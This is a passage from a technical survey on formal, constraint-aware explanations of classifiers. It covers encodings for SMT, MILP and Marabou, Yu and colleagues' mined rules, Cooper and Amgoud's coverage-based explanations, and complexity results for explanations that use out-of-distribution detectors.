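How φ enters the constrained query depends on the solver. SMT solvers accept logical formulas that may contain arithmetic. MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solvers accept linear equations and inequalities, and can restrict some variables to whole numbers. Marabou, the neural network solver, accepts bounds, linear equations and inequalities, and disjunctions ("this or that") over real-valued variables. In the table, g20 and g30 stand for the two income tests, and the last two columns use 1 for yes and 0 for no.

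| Constraint | SMT | MILP | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds on income | `(and (>= income 0) (<= income 500))` | 0 ≤ income ≤ 500 | lower bound 0, upper bound 500 |
| Debt is the sum of loans and cards | `(= debt (+ loans cards))` | debt − loans − cards = 0 | the same equation |
| Threshold link | `(=> g30 g20)` | g30 ≤ g20 | g30 − g20 ≤ 0 |
| E1 is yes or no | declare E1 as Boolean | declare E1 as binary | E1 = 0 or E1 = 1 |
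| Exactly one eye category | one clause for "at least one", six for the pairs | E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 = 1, all binary | the same equation, with a disjunction for each feature |
| Income is zero or at least 5 | `(or (= income 0) (>= income 5))` | 5z ≤ income ≤ 500z, with z binary | income = 0 or income ≥ 5 |

Bounds and linear equations require little extra computation, because in MILP and Marabou they add at most a few rows to a linear program the solver has to solve anyway. Tight bounds can save time, since they may determine in advance whether some ReLUs are active or inactive. Threshold links require just as little computation, and logical solvers handle them by unit propagation. A neural network usually receives income as a single number, so it has no separate tests to link.

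Whole-number conditions and disjunctions take more computation because the solver may have to try each case, and these cases multiply with those of the ReLUs. The five categorical variables in the head-injury study have 2,520 combinations of categories. A solver rarely needs to check them all, since fixing one category at "yes" settles the other features in its group. Late in the deletion loop, however, many groups may be free at once.

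One can avoid this extra work by keeping the equation E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 = 1 but letting the features take any value between 0 and 1. The solver may then return a patient who is half in E1 and half in E2. Abductive explanations remain true, as they do under any looser φ, but may be longer. A contrastive explanation may be wrong, because such a patient may be the only input that supports it.

An SMT solver can express a strict inequality such as "income < $20,000" exactly, but a linear program allows only non-strict ones such as "at most". If incomes are in whole dollars, "at most $19,999" is equivalent. For a quantity that can take any value, someone has to choose a small gap below the threshold, and the proof does not cover inputs in that gap.

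## Rules mined from training data: a test on 24 datasets

Most datasets come without a list of domain rules, and encoding constraints cannot express a fact such as "husbands are married". Yu and colleagues, who supplied the census example, get φ from the data instead. Their program searches a dataset for if-then rules that no row breaks, and adds them all to the solver's query. This avoids writing the rules by hand, but no one has confirmed that they are true. A rule that no row breaks may hold everywhere, or the exceptions may be missing from the data, like the course combination that none of Kisa and colleagues' 100 students had taken.

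### From rows to rules

Yu and colleagues illustrate the method with six people from a simplified version of the census data.

| Row | Education | Status | Occupation | Relationship | Sex | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high school | married | sales | husband | male | 40 to 45 |
| 2 | bachelor's | married | sales | wife | female | at most 40 |
| 3 | master's | married | professional | wife | female | at least 45 |
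| 4 | master's | married | professional | wife | female | at most 40 |
| 5 | dropout | separated | service | not in family | male | at most 40 |
| 6 | dropout | never married | blue-collar | unmarried | male | at least 45 |

The program drops the original table's income column, because income is the class to predict and φ is a condition on inputs only. It then picks one value of one feature, say "Relationship is husband", and treats it as a class to predict from the other features. A rule for "husband" is a set of conditions that at least one husband meets and no non-husband meets. "Married and male" is such a rule, since rows 2 to 4 are not male and rows 5 and 6 are not married. It is minimal, because "married" alone would include the wives and "male" alone would include rows 5 and 6.

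Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, turn this search into a problem for a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver receives hard clauses, which it must satisfy, and soft clauses, of which it satisfies as many as it can. Each yes/no feature gets two variables, p for "the rule requires a yes" and n for "the rule requires a no". If both are false, the rule does not mention the feature. The clauses are:

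- hard: p and n are not both true for the same feature;
- hard: for each row outside the target class, the rule contains at least one condition that the row fails;
- hard: at least one row in the target class meets every condition;
- soft: p is false, and n is false, for every feature.

Every condition in a rule breaks one soft clause, so the best solution is a rule with the fewest possible conditions. The program records the rule, blocks it and calls the solver again until no rules are left for that value. Yu and colleagues repeat this for every value of every feature.

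In the six rows, the shortest rules for "husband" are "people with a high-school education are husbands" and "people who work 40 to 45 hours are husbands". Each has one condition and no exceptions, because only row 1 has either value. A value that occurs in just one row implies everything else in that row, and the hard clauses require only one supporting row. A dataset with thousands of rows rules out most such coincidences, but rare values can still produce them.

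The same rule can turn up several times under different targets. Written as a clause, "married and male implies husband" is "not married, or not male, or husband". "Married and not a husband implies female" and "male and not a husband implies not married" give the same clause. A clause with k literals corresponds to k if-then rules. The program needs only one of these rules, so it blocks the duplicates by giving the solver the clauses it has already found. Yu and colleagues report that this makes the extraction much faster.

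They also cap rules at five conditions, because many long rules never shorten an explanation. The cap reduces the number of rules found per dataset only from 2,116 to 1,964 on average. With or without the cap, extraction took less than 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 dataset versions and less than 50 minutes for the other three.

Older programs for mining association rules can also find these rules. Yu and colleagues ran one of them, Eclat, and required its rules to have no exceptions in the data. It handled 58 of the 62 versions. It returned more rules than the MaxSAT method because it cannot express "not". If a feature can be 0, 1 or 2, Eclat needs separate rules for "is 1" and "is 2", while the MaxSAT method can cover both with "is not 0".

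### The rules in the solver's query

Each rule is a clause, so the solver can take it as an extra condition without translation. Yu and colleagues use Gorji and Rubin's constrained query, with all the mined rules as φ. Gorji and Rubin convert the classifier into a decision diagram, which can become very large when there are many features. Yu and colleagues instead pass the classifier and the rules directly to a SAT or SMT solver, which lets them explain larger models and models with more than two classes. They also use the query for contrastive explanations, with S as the features outside Y.

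One of their examples is a decision list, a list of rules that the classifier tries in order. If Status is married, it predicts a high income. Otherwise, if Sex is male and Relationship is not husband, it predicts a low income. It predicts a high income for everyone else. The man in row 5, who is separated and not in a family, gets a low-income prediction.

| Rules in φ | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
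|---|---|---|
| none | {Status, Relationship, Sex} | {Status}, {Relationship} and {Sex} |
| men who are not in a family are separated | {Relationship, Sex} | {Relationship} and {Sex} |
| the same, and husbands are married | {Relationship, Sex} and {Status, Sex} | {Sex} and {Status, Relationship} |

Under the rule in the second row, any man who is not in a family must be separated, so the solver can no longer return a married one as a counterexample, and the deletion loop can free Status. Gorji and Rubin proved that adding a rule can never make the shortest abductive explanation longer.

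The smallest contrastive explanation, on the other hand, can stay the same size or grow under the constraints, but never shrink. Any input that satisfies φ and changes the class also exists in the unrestricted feature space, so every constrained contrastive explanation contains an unconstrained one. The smallest grows when the rules prevent one feature from changing unless another does. In the third row of the table, the man can no longer become married while staying outside a family, or become a husband while staying separated, so both features have to change at once.

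Yu and colleagues give {Status, Relationship} as a contrastive explanation under the first rule alone, but it also needs the rule that husbands are married. Without that rule, the man could become a husband and remain separated, so changing Relationship would be enough, and {Status} would disappear without a larger explanation replacing it. They describe the same effect in a classifier that tests whether the sum of three yes/no features is odd. If φ requires the first two features to be equal, they can only change together, which never affects the result. The third feature is then the only contrastive explanation.

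### Which rules an explanation used

A user cannot tell from the explanation {Relationship, Sex} which of some 2,000 rules it depends on. The longer version of Yu and colleagues' paper includes an algorithm that identifies them. It first tests whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If it is, the explanation depends on none. Otherwise, the algorithm starts with all the rules and runs the deletion loop on them instead of on the features, discarding each rule that the explanation doesn't need to remain sufficient.

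Suppose φ contains both rules from the decision-list example and the explanation is {Relationship, Sex}. Without any rules, the solver returns a married man who is not in a family as a counterexample, so the explanation must depend on at least one rule. The loop can discard "husbands are married", because Relationship is fixed at "not in family", but it has to keep "men who are not in a family are separated". That rule is based on one person in the six rows, and a user who reads it will probably object that such men may also have never married.

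The explanation is proven for every input that satisfies the rules the loop kept, even if the input breaks hundreds of others. A reader who wants to trust the explanation therefore has to check only those rules. The list is minimal but not unique. If either of two rules would be enough, the loop keeps the one it tests later, so an explanation may still be true when a rule on its list is false. The loop is also slow compared with finding the explanation, since it takes one query for each rule.

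Yu and colleagues used the algorithm to test their cap on rule length. They extracted all rules without a cap, which gave rules with up to seven conditions, and measured the length of those used in explanations. On compas, a dataset about reoffending, at most 1.4% of the used rules had more than five conditions. The share was 3% to 4% on Adult (the census data), about 10% on a loan dataset, and 26% to 29% on recidivism, another reoffending dataset. The cap may therefore leave some explanations on recidivism longer than necessary, though still true.

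### Shorter abductive and longer contrastive explanations

The experiments cover 24 public datasets. Yu and colleagues divided numerical features into 4, 5 or 6 intervals, which gave 62 versions. The numbers fit if 19 datasets appear three times and five appear once, so an average over the 62 versions probably gives the first group three times the weight. They trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of each version:

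- decision lists, which classified 76.47% of the test inputs correctly on average;
- boosted trees, with 25 trees of depth three for each class (76.17%);
- binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values (80.31%).

For every test input, they then computed up to 20 of the smallest abductive explanations and up to 20 of the smallest contrastive ones, with and without the mined rules. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation on four of the datasets, with numerical features divided into six intervals.

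| Dataset | Classifier | Abductive, without → with rules | Contrastive, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | decision list | 7.46 → 3.65 | 1.00 → 1.60 |
| Adult | boosted trees | 5.02 → 2.84 | 1.10 → 2.13 |
| Adult | binarized network | 7.51 → 3.00 | 1.40 → 2.15 |
| compas | decision list | 5.65 → 3.74 | 1.01 → 1.15 |
| compas | boosted trees | 3.91 → 3.09 | 1.06 → 1.15 |
| compas | binarized network | 4.40 → 2.79 | 1.19 → 1.30 |
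| lending | decision list | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.00 → 1.41 |
| lending | boosted trees | 1.99 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 2.04 |
| lending | binarized network | 4.36 → 2.49 | 1.35 → 1.90 |
| recidivism | decision list | 9.51 → 5.58 | 1.00 → 1.23 |
| recidivism | boosted trees | 6.04 → 4.04 | 1.17 → 1.67 |
| recidivism | binarized network | 7.01 → 4.01 | 1.42 → 1.82 |

On Adult, the abductive explanations lost between 43% and 60% of their features. On the loan data, those for boosted trees barely shrank, since two features were already enough, but the contrastive explanations doubled in size. Across all datasets, the smallest abductive explanation of some inputs fell from 14 features to 2 for decision lists, from 11 to 2 for boosted trees and from 17 to 2 for binarized networks. Some contrastive explanations grew from 1 feature to 14 or 15.

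Without the rules, changing a single feature was enough to reverse almost every decision the decision lists made. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that many unconstrained contrastive explanations rely on people who cannot exist. The longer explanations found with the rules are more trustworthy if the rules are true. If a rule is false, they may include changes that a real person would not need to make.

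Adding about 2,000 clauses to every query does not slow the solver down much. The table shows the average time per explanation in milliseconds.

| Classifier | Abductive, without → with rules | Contrastive, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| decision list | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| boosted trees | 80 → 82 | 97 → 151 |
| binarized network | 196 → 152 | 179 → 199 |

In the longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues claim that the rules make abductive explanations significantly faster to compute for all three kinds of classifier. These averages do not support that claim for boosted trees, and in the 2023 AAAI conference version they claim a speed-up only for decision lists. Contrastive explanations take longer to compute with the rules. For decision lists, they attribute this to the larger explanations requiring more queries. With Eclat's larger sets of rules, abductive explanations of boosted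 trees also became slower to compute, although the effect on explanation size was similar.

### LIME, SHAP and Anchor with and without the rules

Yu and colleagues also used the mined rules to re-examine three popular heuristic explainers. Anchor (the method from *Anchors*) returns a set of features, while LIME and SHAP give each feature a weight. LIME gets its weights from a simple model that approximates the classifier near v, and SHAP gets them by dividing the prediction among the features. For LIME and SHAP, they used the features whose weights supported the decision as the explanation. They tested each explanation first without the rules and then with them, and counted it as correct if the solver could prove it sufficient.

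| Explainer | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.06% → 31.06% | 38.26% → 60.63% | 8.2% → 47.88% |
| SHAP | 49.47% → 91.72% | 72.89% → 93.75% | 58.89% → 95.0% |
| Anchor | 24.03% → 73.85% | 13.85% → 73.0% | 6.57% → 70.1% |

The explainers do not use the mined rules, so only the test for correctness changes. Assuming the rules are valid, Yu and colleagues take the view that the first test was unfair because it rejected explanations on the basis of inputs such as female husbands and unmarried wives. Once the rules exclude such inputs, SHAP's explanations of decision lists count as correct 92% of the time instead of 49%.

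On the other reading, the test became easier. Each added rule can only remove counterexamples, so the score cannot fall, whether the rule is true or false. If φ allowed only v, every explainer would score 100%. The increase is therefore no evidence that the excluded counterexamples were impossible.

The score without rules is a lower bound, since an explanation that is sufficient for all inputs is sufficient for the realistic ones. The score with rules is neither a lower nor an upper bound, because mined rules may exclude real people, which makes the score too high, and may fail to exclude impossible ones, which makes it too low. To decide between the two readings, one could collect the counterexamples that the rules excluded, identify the rule that excluded each one, and ask a domain expert whether that rule is true.

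A high score also does not make an explanation concise. Yu and colleagues ran the deletion loop on the heuristic explanations that had passed, and it removed features from most of them. It could remove more with the rules than without them.

### Accurate one at a time

The main evidence that the rules are true is a test on held-out data. Yu and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, mined rules from four and checked them on the fifth, using each part in turn as the test set. They defined the accuracy of a rule as the share of held-out inputs that do not break it. (Later versions of the paper mistakenly define it as the share that do, but the formula in the first version is correct.) Average accuracy was 99.08% over all rules and above 99% for every rule length from one to five.

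This figure can make rules look more reliable than they are, partly because an input that does not meet a rule's conditions cannot break it. If a rule applies to 2% of people and is wrong about half of them, its accuracy is still 99%. But a solver uses the rule only to exclude inputs that meet its conditions, and the rule is wrong about half of those. For explanations, a more informative figure would be how often a rule is right when it applies.

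The average also describes one rule at a time, whereas the query requires x to satisfy all of them at once. If each of 2,116 rules fails on 0.92% of held-out inputs, the average input breaks

2,116 × 0.0092 ≈ 19 rules.

With the cap of five conditions that Yu and colleagues used for the explanations, there are 1,964 rules and the result is about 18. This is only an illustration, because it multiplies two averages over different datasets. The true number is lower if the datasets with the most rules also have the most accurate rules.

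Even a correct average would not show how many inputs break at least one rule. If the rules failed independently of one another, only about three inputs in a billion would satisfy all 2,116. At the other extreme, if the same 0.92% of inputs broke every rule and the rest broke none, φ as a whole would be 99.08% accurate. The true figure is probably in between, since a person with a rare value is likely to break many rules together. Counting the held-out inputs that satisfy every rule would measure it directly, but Yu and colleagues report only the accuracy of individual rules.

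A single explanation may depend on only a few of the 2,000 rules, so the joint accuracy of all of them matters less for it. The algorithm for finding the used rules could therefore also help test an explanation, by counting how often held-out inputs that match the explanation break any of the rules it depends on. The study reports the lengths of the used rules but not their accuracy.

Yu and colleagues recommend using validation data, when available, to discard rules that do poorly. This removes the worst rules but doesn't help with exceptions that are also missing from the validation data. Another option is to drop the claim that exceptions never occur. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines S as sufficient if the class stays the same with at least a chosen probability when the other features are drawn from a distribution. A rare person who breaks a pattern then lowers the probability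 slightly instead of being ruled out. However, the explanation no longer guarantees the class for every possible input, and someone has to supply the distribution.

### When the explained person breaks a rule

The study explains the held-out inputs, and the definition of a constrained explanation requires v to satisfy φ, which Yu and colleagues state as a condition of their theorems. They explain every test input but do not report how many broke a mined rule or what the program did when one did. They also do not say whether the rules for this experiment came only from the training part of the data. If the rules came from the whole dataset, no test input can break one, but the rules were then fitted to the same inputs they help to explain. If they came from the training part, the 99% figure suggests that at least some test inputs broke a rule.

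For such an input, the query can produce a vacuous guarantee. In the decision list example, the rule "people who are not in a family are separated" also has no exceptions in the six rows, but a man who is not in a family and has never married breaks it. No input that satisfies φ shares those two values, so the solver cannot find a counterexample, and {Status, Relationship} passes as an explanation of his low-income prediction. Yet the decision list predicts a high income for a woman with the same two values. The explanation leaves out Sex, which the decision depends on, and the same two features would also pass as an explanation of a high-income prediction.

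This could have affected the results, since two values that contradict each other under φ are enough to end the search for a smallest explanation. Some of the drops from 14 or 17 features to 2 may have happened this way, although a true rule that makes most features redundant would have the same effect. A heuristic explanation that included the contradictory values would also count as correct. SHAP would benefit if its explanations list many features, because a longer list is more likely to include those values.

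A program can easily detect this problem by checking v against each rule before explaining it, which requires no solver. If the program removes every rule that v breaks, the explanation covers at least v itself. But other people may break the remaining rules, and the guarantee still does not cover them.

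## Explanations that owe their truth to the constraint: selecting by coverage

A constrained explanation can mislead even if every rule in φ is true and v satisfies them all. Yu and colleagues give an example with three yes/no votes a, b and c. The classifier returns class 1 if at least two votes are 1. The input is v = (1, 1, 0), and φ states that if c is 0, then a and b are both 1. Five of the eight inputs satisfy φ.

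| a | b | c | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (the explained input v) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without φ, the only abductive explanation is {a, b}. With φ, each of {a}, {b} and {c} is sufficient alone, and the deletion loop returns {c} if it frees a and b first. A user would then read that the majority voted yes because c voted no. The majority does vote yes on every possible input where c votes no, but c's vote counts against class 1. {c} is sufficient only because φ guarantees that a and b both vote yes whenever c votes no.

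The explanations "a = 1" and "b = 1" each match three of the five possible inputs, while "c = 0" matches only v. Cooper and Amgoud use this difference in coverage to discard explanations like {c}.

### Superfluous and redundant explanations

Cooper and Amgoud distinguish integrity constraints, which rule out inputs ("men cannot be pregnant"), from dependency constraints, under which some values imply others ("a pregnant person is a woman"). The two examples are logically equivalent, so the distinction is between two uses of the same rule. Gorji and Rubin use the constraint φ only to keep impossible inputs out of the solver's query. Cooper and Amgoud also use it to compare explanations, because under φ one explanation may follow from another.

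They call an explanation superfluous if it holds only through a correlation with what the classifier uses. One of their examples has two features, which we can read as rain and a wet road, and a constraint φ that rain makes the road wet. The classifier ignores the road and returns 1 exactly when it is not raining. On a dry day with a dry road, "no rain" explains the decision, but so does "dry road", because under φ a dry road implies no rain.

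An explanation can also be redundant even when the classifier uses its feature. Suppose a classifier returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, {woman} and {pregnant} are both abductive explanations, with or without the rule that every pregnant person is a woman. Under that rule, {pregnant} adds nothing because {woman} already covers every pregnant person.

Such explanations can outnumber the useful ones enormously. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, the last of n features is 1 exactly when at least half of n, rounded down, of the other features are 1, and the classifier reads only that last feature. With n = 21, this could be an exam with 20 questions and a pass mark of 10, where the classifier looks only at whether the student passed. For a student who answered everything correctly, {passed} is an explanation. So is every set of ten correct answers,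 because ten correct answers guarantee a pass and nine do not. That makes 184,756 further explanations of a classifier that reads one feature. (Cooper and Amgoud's formula gives a larger number because it chooses from all n features instead of the other n − 1.)

### Keeping the most general explanations

The coverage of a set S is the set of possible inputs that match it:

cov(S) = all x that satisfy φ and agree with v on S.

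Cooper and Amgoud define S as a coverage-based explanation if it is sufficient under φ and no other sufficient set covers everything S covers and more. In the majority vote, {c} covers only v, while {a} covers v and two other inputs, so {c} is excluded. Neither {a} nor {b} covers everything the other does, so both remain.

The same test removes "dry road", which covers one of the three possible combinations of rain and road, while "no rain" covers two. It also removes {pregnant}. In the exam, each set of ten answers covers 1,024 possible answer sheets. {passed} covers 616,666, including all of those, so only {passed} remains.

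This definition does not require S to be subset-minimal. Cooper and Amgoud show this with three yes/no features A, B and C, where φ requires A = B and the class is 1 exactly when A is 1. For v = (1, 1, 0), the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} all cover the same two inputs, so all three are coverage-based explanations. Cooper and Amgoud therefore define two narrower types. A minimal coverage-based explanation contains no smaller one, which leaves {A} and {B}. A preferred coverage-based explanation is one chosen from the minimal explanations with the same coverage, so only {A} or {B} is kept.

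Of the eight explanations in Gorji and Rubin's head-injury study, coverage removes the four that contain "A1", because the four with "not A6, not A7" match the same patients and more. The remaining four have the same coverage, so the preferred type keeps only one of them, but the definition doesn't require it to be the one with four literals rather than the one with nine. In the tic-tac-toe example with no doubled marks, coverage removes the six variants that require an X where a blank square would be enough.

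If φ excludes nothing, the minimal coverage-based explanations are exactly the ordinary abductive ones, because two different sets then never have the same coverage, and one set covers more than another only if it is a subset of the other.

### Searching for a more general rival

The gain in generality makes explanations harder to compute. To show that S is a coverage-based explanation, one has to show that every rival set that would cover more than S has a counterexample. This question has the form "for every rival there is an input such that ...", while a SAT solver answers only "is there an input such that ...". Cooper and Amgoud prove that the test is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the complexity class that contains problems of the "for every, there is" form. Researchers generally believe that some of these problems are harder than anything in NP.

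The algorithm starts with a sufficient set S and builds a list L of every feature whose value in v follows from S and φ. Any set that covers every input S covers can contain only features from L, since any other feature would exclude some of those inputs. The algorithm searches the subsets of L for one that is sufficient and does not imply S. If it finds one, it replaces S with that set and starts again.

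In the majority vote, suppose S = {c}. Together, c = 0 and φ imply that a and b are 1, so L = {a, b, c}. The subset {a} is sufficient, and it does not imply c = 0, because all three votes can be 1. The algorithm therefore replaces {c} with {a}. Now L contains only a, since a = 1 implies nothing about the other votes. The only other candidate is the empty set, which is not sufficient, so the algorithm stops.

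L loses at least one feature each round, so there are at most n rounds for n features. But a single round may have to go through exponentially many subsets of L. If φ implies little beyond S, L is short and the search is easy, and with no constraints the algorithm does the same work as the deletion loop. Cooper and Amgoud analyse only the worst case and report no running times, so it is unclear how often real constraints lead to long searches. Finding one minimal or preferred explanation takes up to 2n extra solver queries. Cooper and Amgoud leave listing all the preferred explanations as an open problem.

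### Checking a sample instead of the feature space

Cooper and Amgoud also propose a version that takes much less computation, which replaces the feature space with a sample of m inputs, such as the training data. S is then sufficient if every sampled input that agrees with v on S has the same class as v. This is the constrained definition with "x is in the sample" as φ. Checking it requires only the classifier's output for each sampled input, not a solver or a description of the classifier.

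Testing one set takes time proportional to mn, or about half a million comparisons for 10,000 rows and 50 features. Finding a subset-minimal set takes time proportional to mn². Finding a coverage-based one takes time proportional to at most m²n², which is 2.5 × 10¹¹ in this example, so it is slow but no longer exponential.

In exchange, the explanations lose a property that Cooper and Amgoud call coherence. Two explanations are coherent if they belong to the same class or no possible input matches both. Explanations that hold for all possible inputs are always coherent, because an input that matched explanations of two classes would have to be assigned both classes. Explanations that hold only on a sample can be incoherent, because the sample may not contain any input that matches both.

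In one example, a classifier predicts whether a second-hand car is expensive, and the sample contains four cars. Two white cars and a blue one have high power and are expensive, while a red car has medium power and is not expensive. "High power" is therefore a sufficient reason for "expensive", and "red" is a sufficient reason for "not expensive". If a red car with high power can exist, it matches both explanations. The classifier gives that car only one class, so at least one explanation is false. One can detect this clash without running the classifier on the car, but the absence of clashes does not prove that the explanations are true.

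Selecting by coverage does not prevent the clash, because "high power" covers all three expensive cars and "red" covers the cheap one. Choosing "medium power" for the cheap car would avoid it, since that also explains the car and cannot clash with "high power". But Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that such a choice is not always available. Any method that finds an explanation for every row, and never includes a feature the sample does not require, must produce clashes on some samples. An example with four invented cars shows why.

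| Car | Power | Colour | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | white | expensive |
| 2 | medium | white | cheap |
| 3 | low | red | cheap |
| 4 | low | blue | expensive |

"White" cannot explain car 1 because car 2 is also white, so the only explanation without an unnecessary feature is "high power". Similarly, "low power" cannot explain car 3 because car 4 also has low power, which leaves only "red". These two explanations conflict on a red car with high power. Avoiding the conflict means keeping a feature that the sample does not require, such as "white" in the explanation "high power and white" for car 1.

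Amgoud and colleagues propose two ways to avoid clashes and try them on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes. In this dataset, "gives milk" is enough to explain why an antelope is a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to explain why a crow is a bird. Their first method accepts an explanation only if it doesn't clash with any sample-based explanation of an animal in another class. The antelope's explanation then has to include "no feathers" to contradict the crow's, and needs similar conditions to contradict the others. One such explanation uses 14 of the 16 features, and removing any of them makes it unacceptable. Amgoud and colleagues concede that an explanation this long is not very informative.

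Part of this length comes from animals that do not exist. Their definition has no φ, so an animal that has feathers and gives milk counts as a clash, although the dataset contains no such animal. If a rule excluded that combination, "gives milk" and "has feathers" would be coherent in Cooper and Amgoud's sense.

The second method fits a decision tree that agrees with the classifier on every row of the sample, then explains the tree over the whole feature space. The tree gives each input only one class, so its explanations cannot clash. In the zoo example, the tree tests milk first and classifies every animal that gives milk as a mammal. "Gives milk" is again enough for the antelope, and every explanation of a bird now has to include "gives no milk". But many trees agree with the classifier on the sample and differ elsewhere, so the explanation is guaranteed only for the tree the method happened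 to choose.

Cooper and Amgoud compare the types of explanation by seven properties. All the types in the table below satisfy three of them: every possible input has an explanation, no explanation is empty, and every explanation satisfies φ. For each type, the table shows the other four properties and how hard it is to test whether a given set is an explanation of that type.

| Type of explanation | Testing a set | No unnecessary features | No clashes between classes | None follows from a more general one | No two with the same coverage |
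|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | at most n + 1 solver queries | yes | yes | no | no |
| Coverage-based | Π₂ᵖ-complete | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimal coverage-based | Π₂ᵖ-complete | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Preferred coverage-based | Π₂ᵖ-complete | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Subset-minimal, from a sample | polynomial time | yes | no | no | no |
| Coverage-based, from a sample | polynomial time | no | no | no | no |
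| Minimal coverage-based, from a sample | polynomial time | yes | no | no | no |
| Preferred coverage-based, from a sample | polynomial time | yes | no | yes | yes |

Only the preferred type computed from the whole feature space has all seven properties. On a sample, coverage is less reliable because the rows that make one explanation more general than another may be missing. The two then appear equally general, and the preferred type may keep the wrong one.

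### Features the classifier never reads

Coverage cannot distinguish between explanations that match the same possible inputs. In the example where φ requires A = B, suppose the classifier uses only A. Then {B} is still an explanation, even though the classifier doesn't use B. {A} and {B} have the same coverage, so the preferred type may return either.

A better measure of coverage would not show which feature the classifier reads. A classifier that reads only B gives the same class as this one to every possible input, and Gorji and Rubin's second requirement is that two such classifiers have the same explanations. The two differ only on impossible inputs, so a simple way to find out which feature this classifier reads is to test both explanations again without φ. {A} is still sufficient, but {B} fails on an input with A = 0 and B = 1.

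Applied to the majority vote, this test shows that {a} and {b} are also true only because of φ. Without φ, the input (1, 0, 0) matches "a = 1" but receives class 0. The set {a, b} holds without φ, but it is not selected by coverage because {a} covers more inputs. A preference for general explanations can therefore replace an explanation that is true of the classifier alone with one that fails if φ is false.

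Selecting by coverage does not always remove votes that count against the decision either. Suppose there is a fourth vote d, the classifier returns 1 if at least two of the four votes are 1, and φ requires that if c is 0, then at least two of a, b and d are 1. For the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0, each of {a}, {b} and {c} is again sufficient. {c} covers four of the twelve possible inputs. {a} misses the one where only b and d are 1, and {b} misses the one where only a and d are 1. No sufficient set covers all four of those inputs plus others, so "c = 0" remains a coverage-based explanation of class 1.

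Counting inputs would rank {c} below the other two, which cover seven inputs each. But a count weights rare and common combinations equally, and it changes with the number of values each feature has. Cooper and Amgoud's comparison by inclusion avoids both problems but leaves many pairs of explanations unranked.

### When a shorter explanation is better

Preferring more general explanations also conflicts with the original reason for adding constraints, which was to shorten explanations. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness. Cooper and Amgoud also value brevity, because people can process only so much information, but they consider it only after using coverage to rule out the less general explanations.

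Selecting by coverage can favor a much longer explanation. For example, a classifier might accept an application if it has a clerk's stamp or if all ten required documents are present. Clerks stamp an application only when all ten documents are present, and φ contains this rule. For a stamped application, {stamp} is an explanation with a single feature, and it is true with or without φ. Under φ, the set of ten documents covers every stamped application as well as complete applications without a stamp, so selecting by coverage discards {stamp} and keeps the set of ten.

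Gorji and Rubin proved that constraints never make the shortest explanation longer, but this guarantee does not hold when explanations are selected by coverage. Here the shortest one selected has one feature without φ and ten with it. The stamp is probably the better explanation for an applicant who only wants to know why her own application succeeded. If she wants to know which other applications would succeed, the ten documents are more informative, because a complete application does not need the stamp.

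## A learned detector of unrealistic inputs: how much harder explaining becomes

It is hard to write rules for which grids of pixels look like a digit, and short if-then rules mined from the pixels would probably miss most of what matters. A common alternative is to train a second model, an out-of-distribution detector, which returns 1 if an input resembles the data and 0 otherwise. The detector can then serve as φ. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) analyze how this affects the difficulty of finding explanations.

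Amir and colleagues consider a decision tree that distinguishes low-resolution images of 0 from images of 1. Finding one abductive explanation of the tree alone takes polynomial time. But distinguishing a 0 or a 1 from every other possible image may be much harder than distinguishing them from each other, so the detector may have to be a neural network. They show that with such a detector, finding an explanation of the same tree is NP-hard.

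A small invented tree shows how the detector can shorten an explanation. The tree classifies images of 5 × 7 black or white pixels. It predicts 0 if the centre pixel is white and the middle pixel of the left edge is black, and 1 otherwise. For a well-drawn 0, the only abductive explanation is {centre, left edge}. The deletion loop cannot free the left edge because the solver finds an image where both pixels are white, which the tree classifies as 1. A good detector rejects that image, since a proper 1 has a black centre and a proper 0 has a black left edge. With the detector as φ, {centre} is therefore sufficient.

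### Three queries

Amir and colleagues study three queries about classifiers with yes/no features:

- Smallest sufficient set: is there a set S of at most k features such that every completion that satisfies φ receives class c?
- Smallest change: is there an input that satisfies φ, differs from v in at most k features and receives another class?
- Counting completions: for a given S, how many completions satisfy φ and receive another class?

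In the example, the detector reduces the smallest sufficient set from two pixels to one, but it can increase the number of pixels that must change to flip the prediction. Without the detector, blackening the centre is enough to turn the prediction into 1, although the result is a 0 with a dot in it. If the detector rejects that image, more pixels have to change. The detector also reduces the number of completions that change the prediction. If only the centre is fixed (S = {centre}), there are about 17 billion completions, and the half with a white left edge receive class 1. With a perfect detector, no accepted completion receives class 1.

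Three complexity classes describe how hard these queries are in the worst case. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems of the form "there is an S such that for every x ...". The class Π₂ᵖ in Cooper and Amgoud's result puts the "for every" part first. #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

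The table gives Amir and colleagues' results for trees and for linear classifiers, which return 1 if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold.

| Query | Tree alone | Tree, network as detector | Linear classifier alone | Linear classifier, network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete |
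| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

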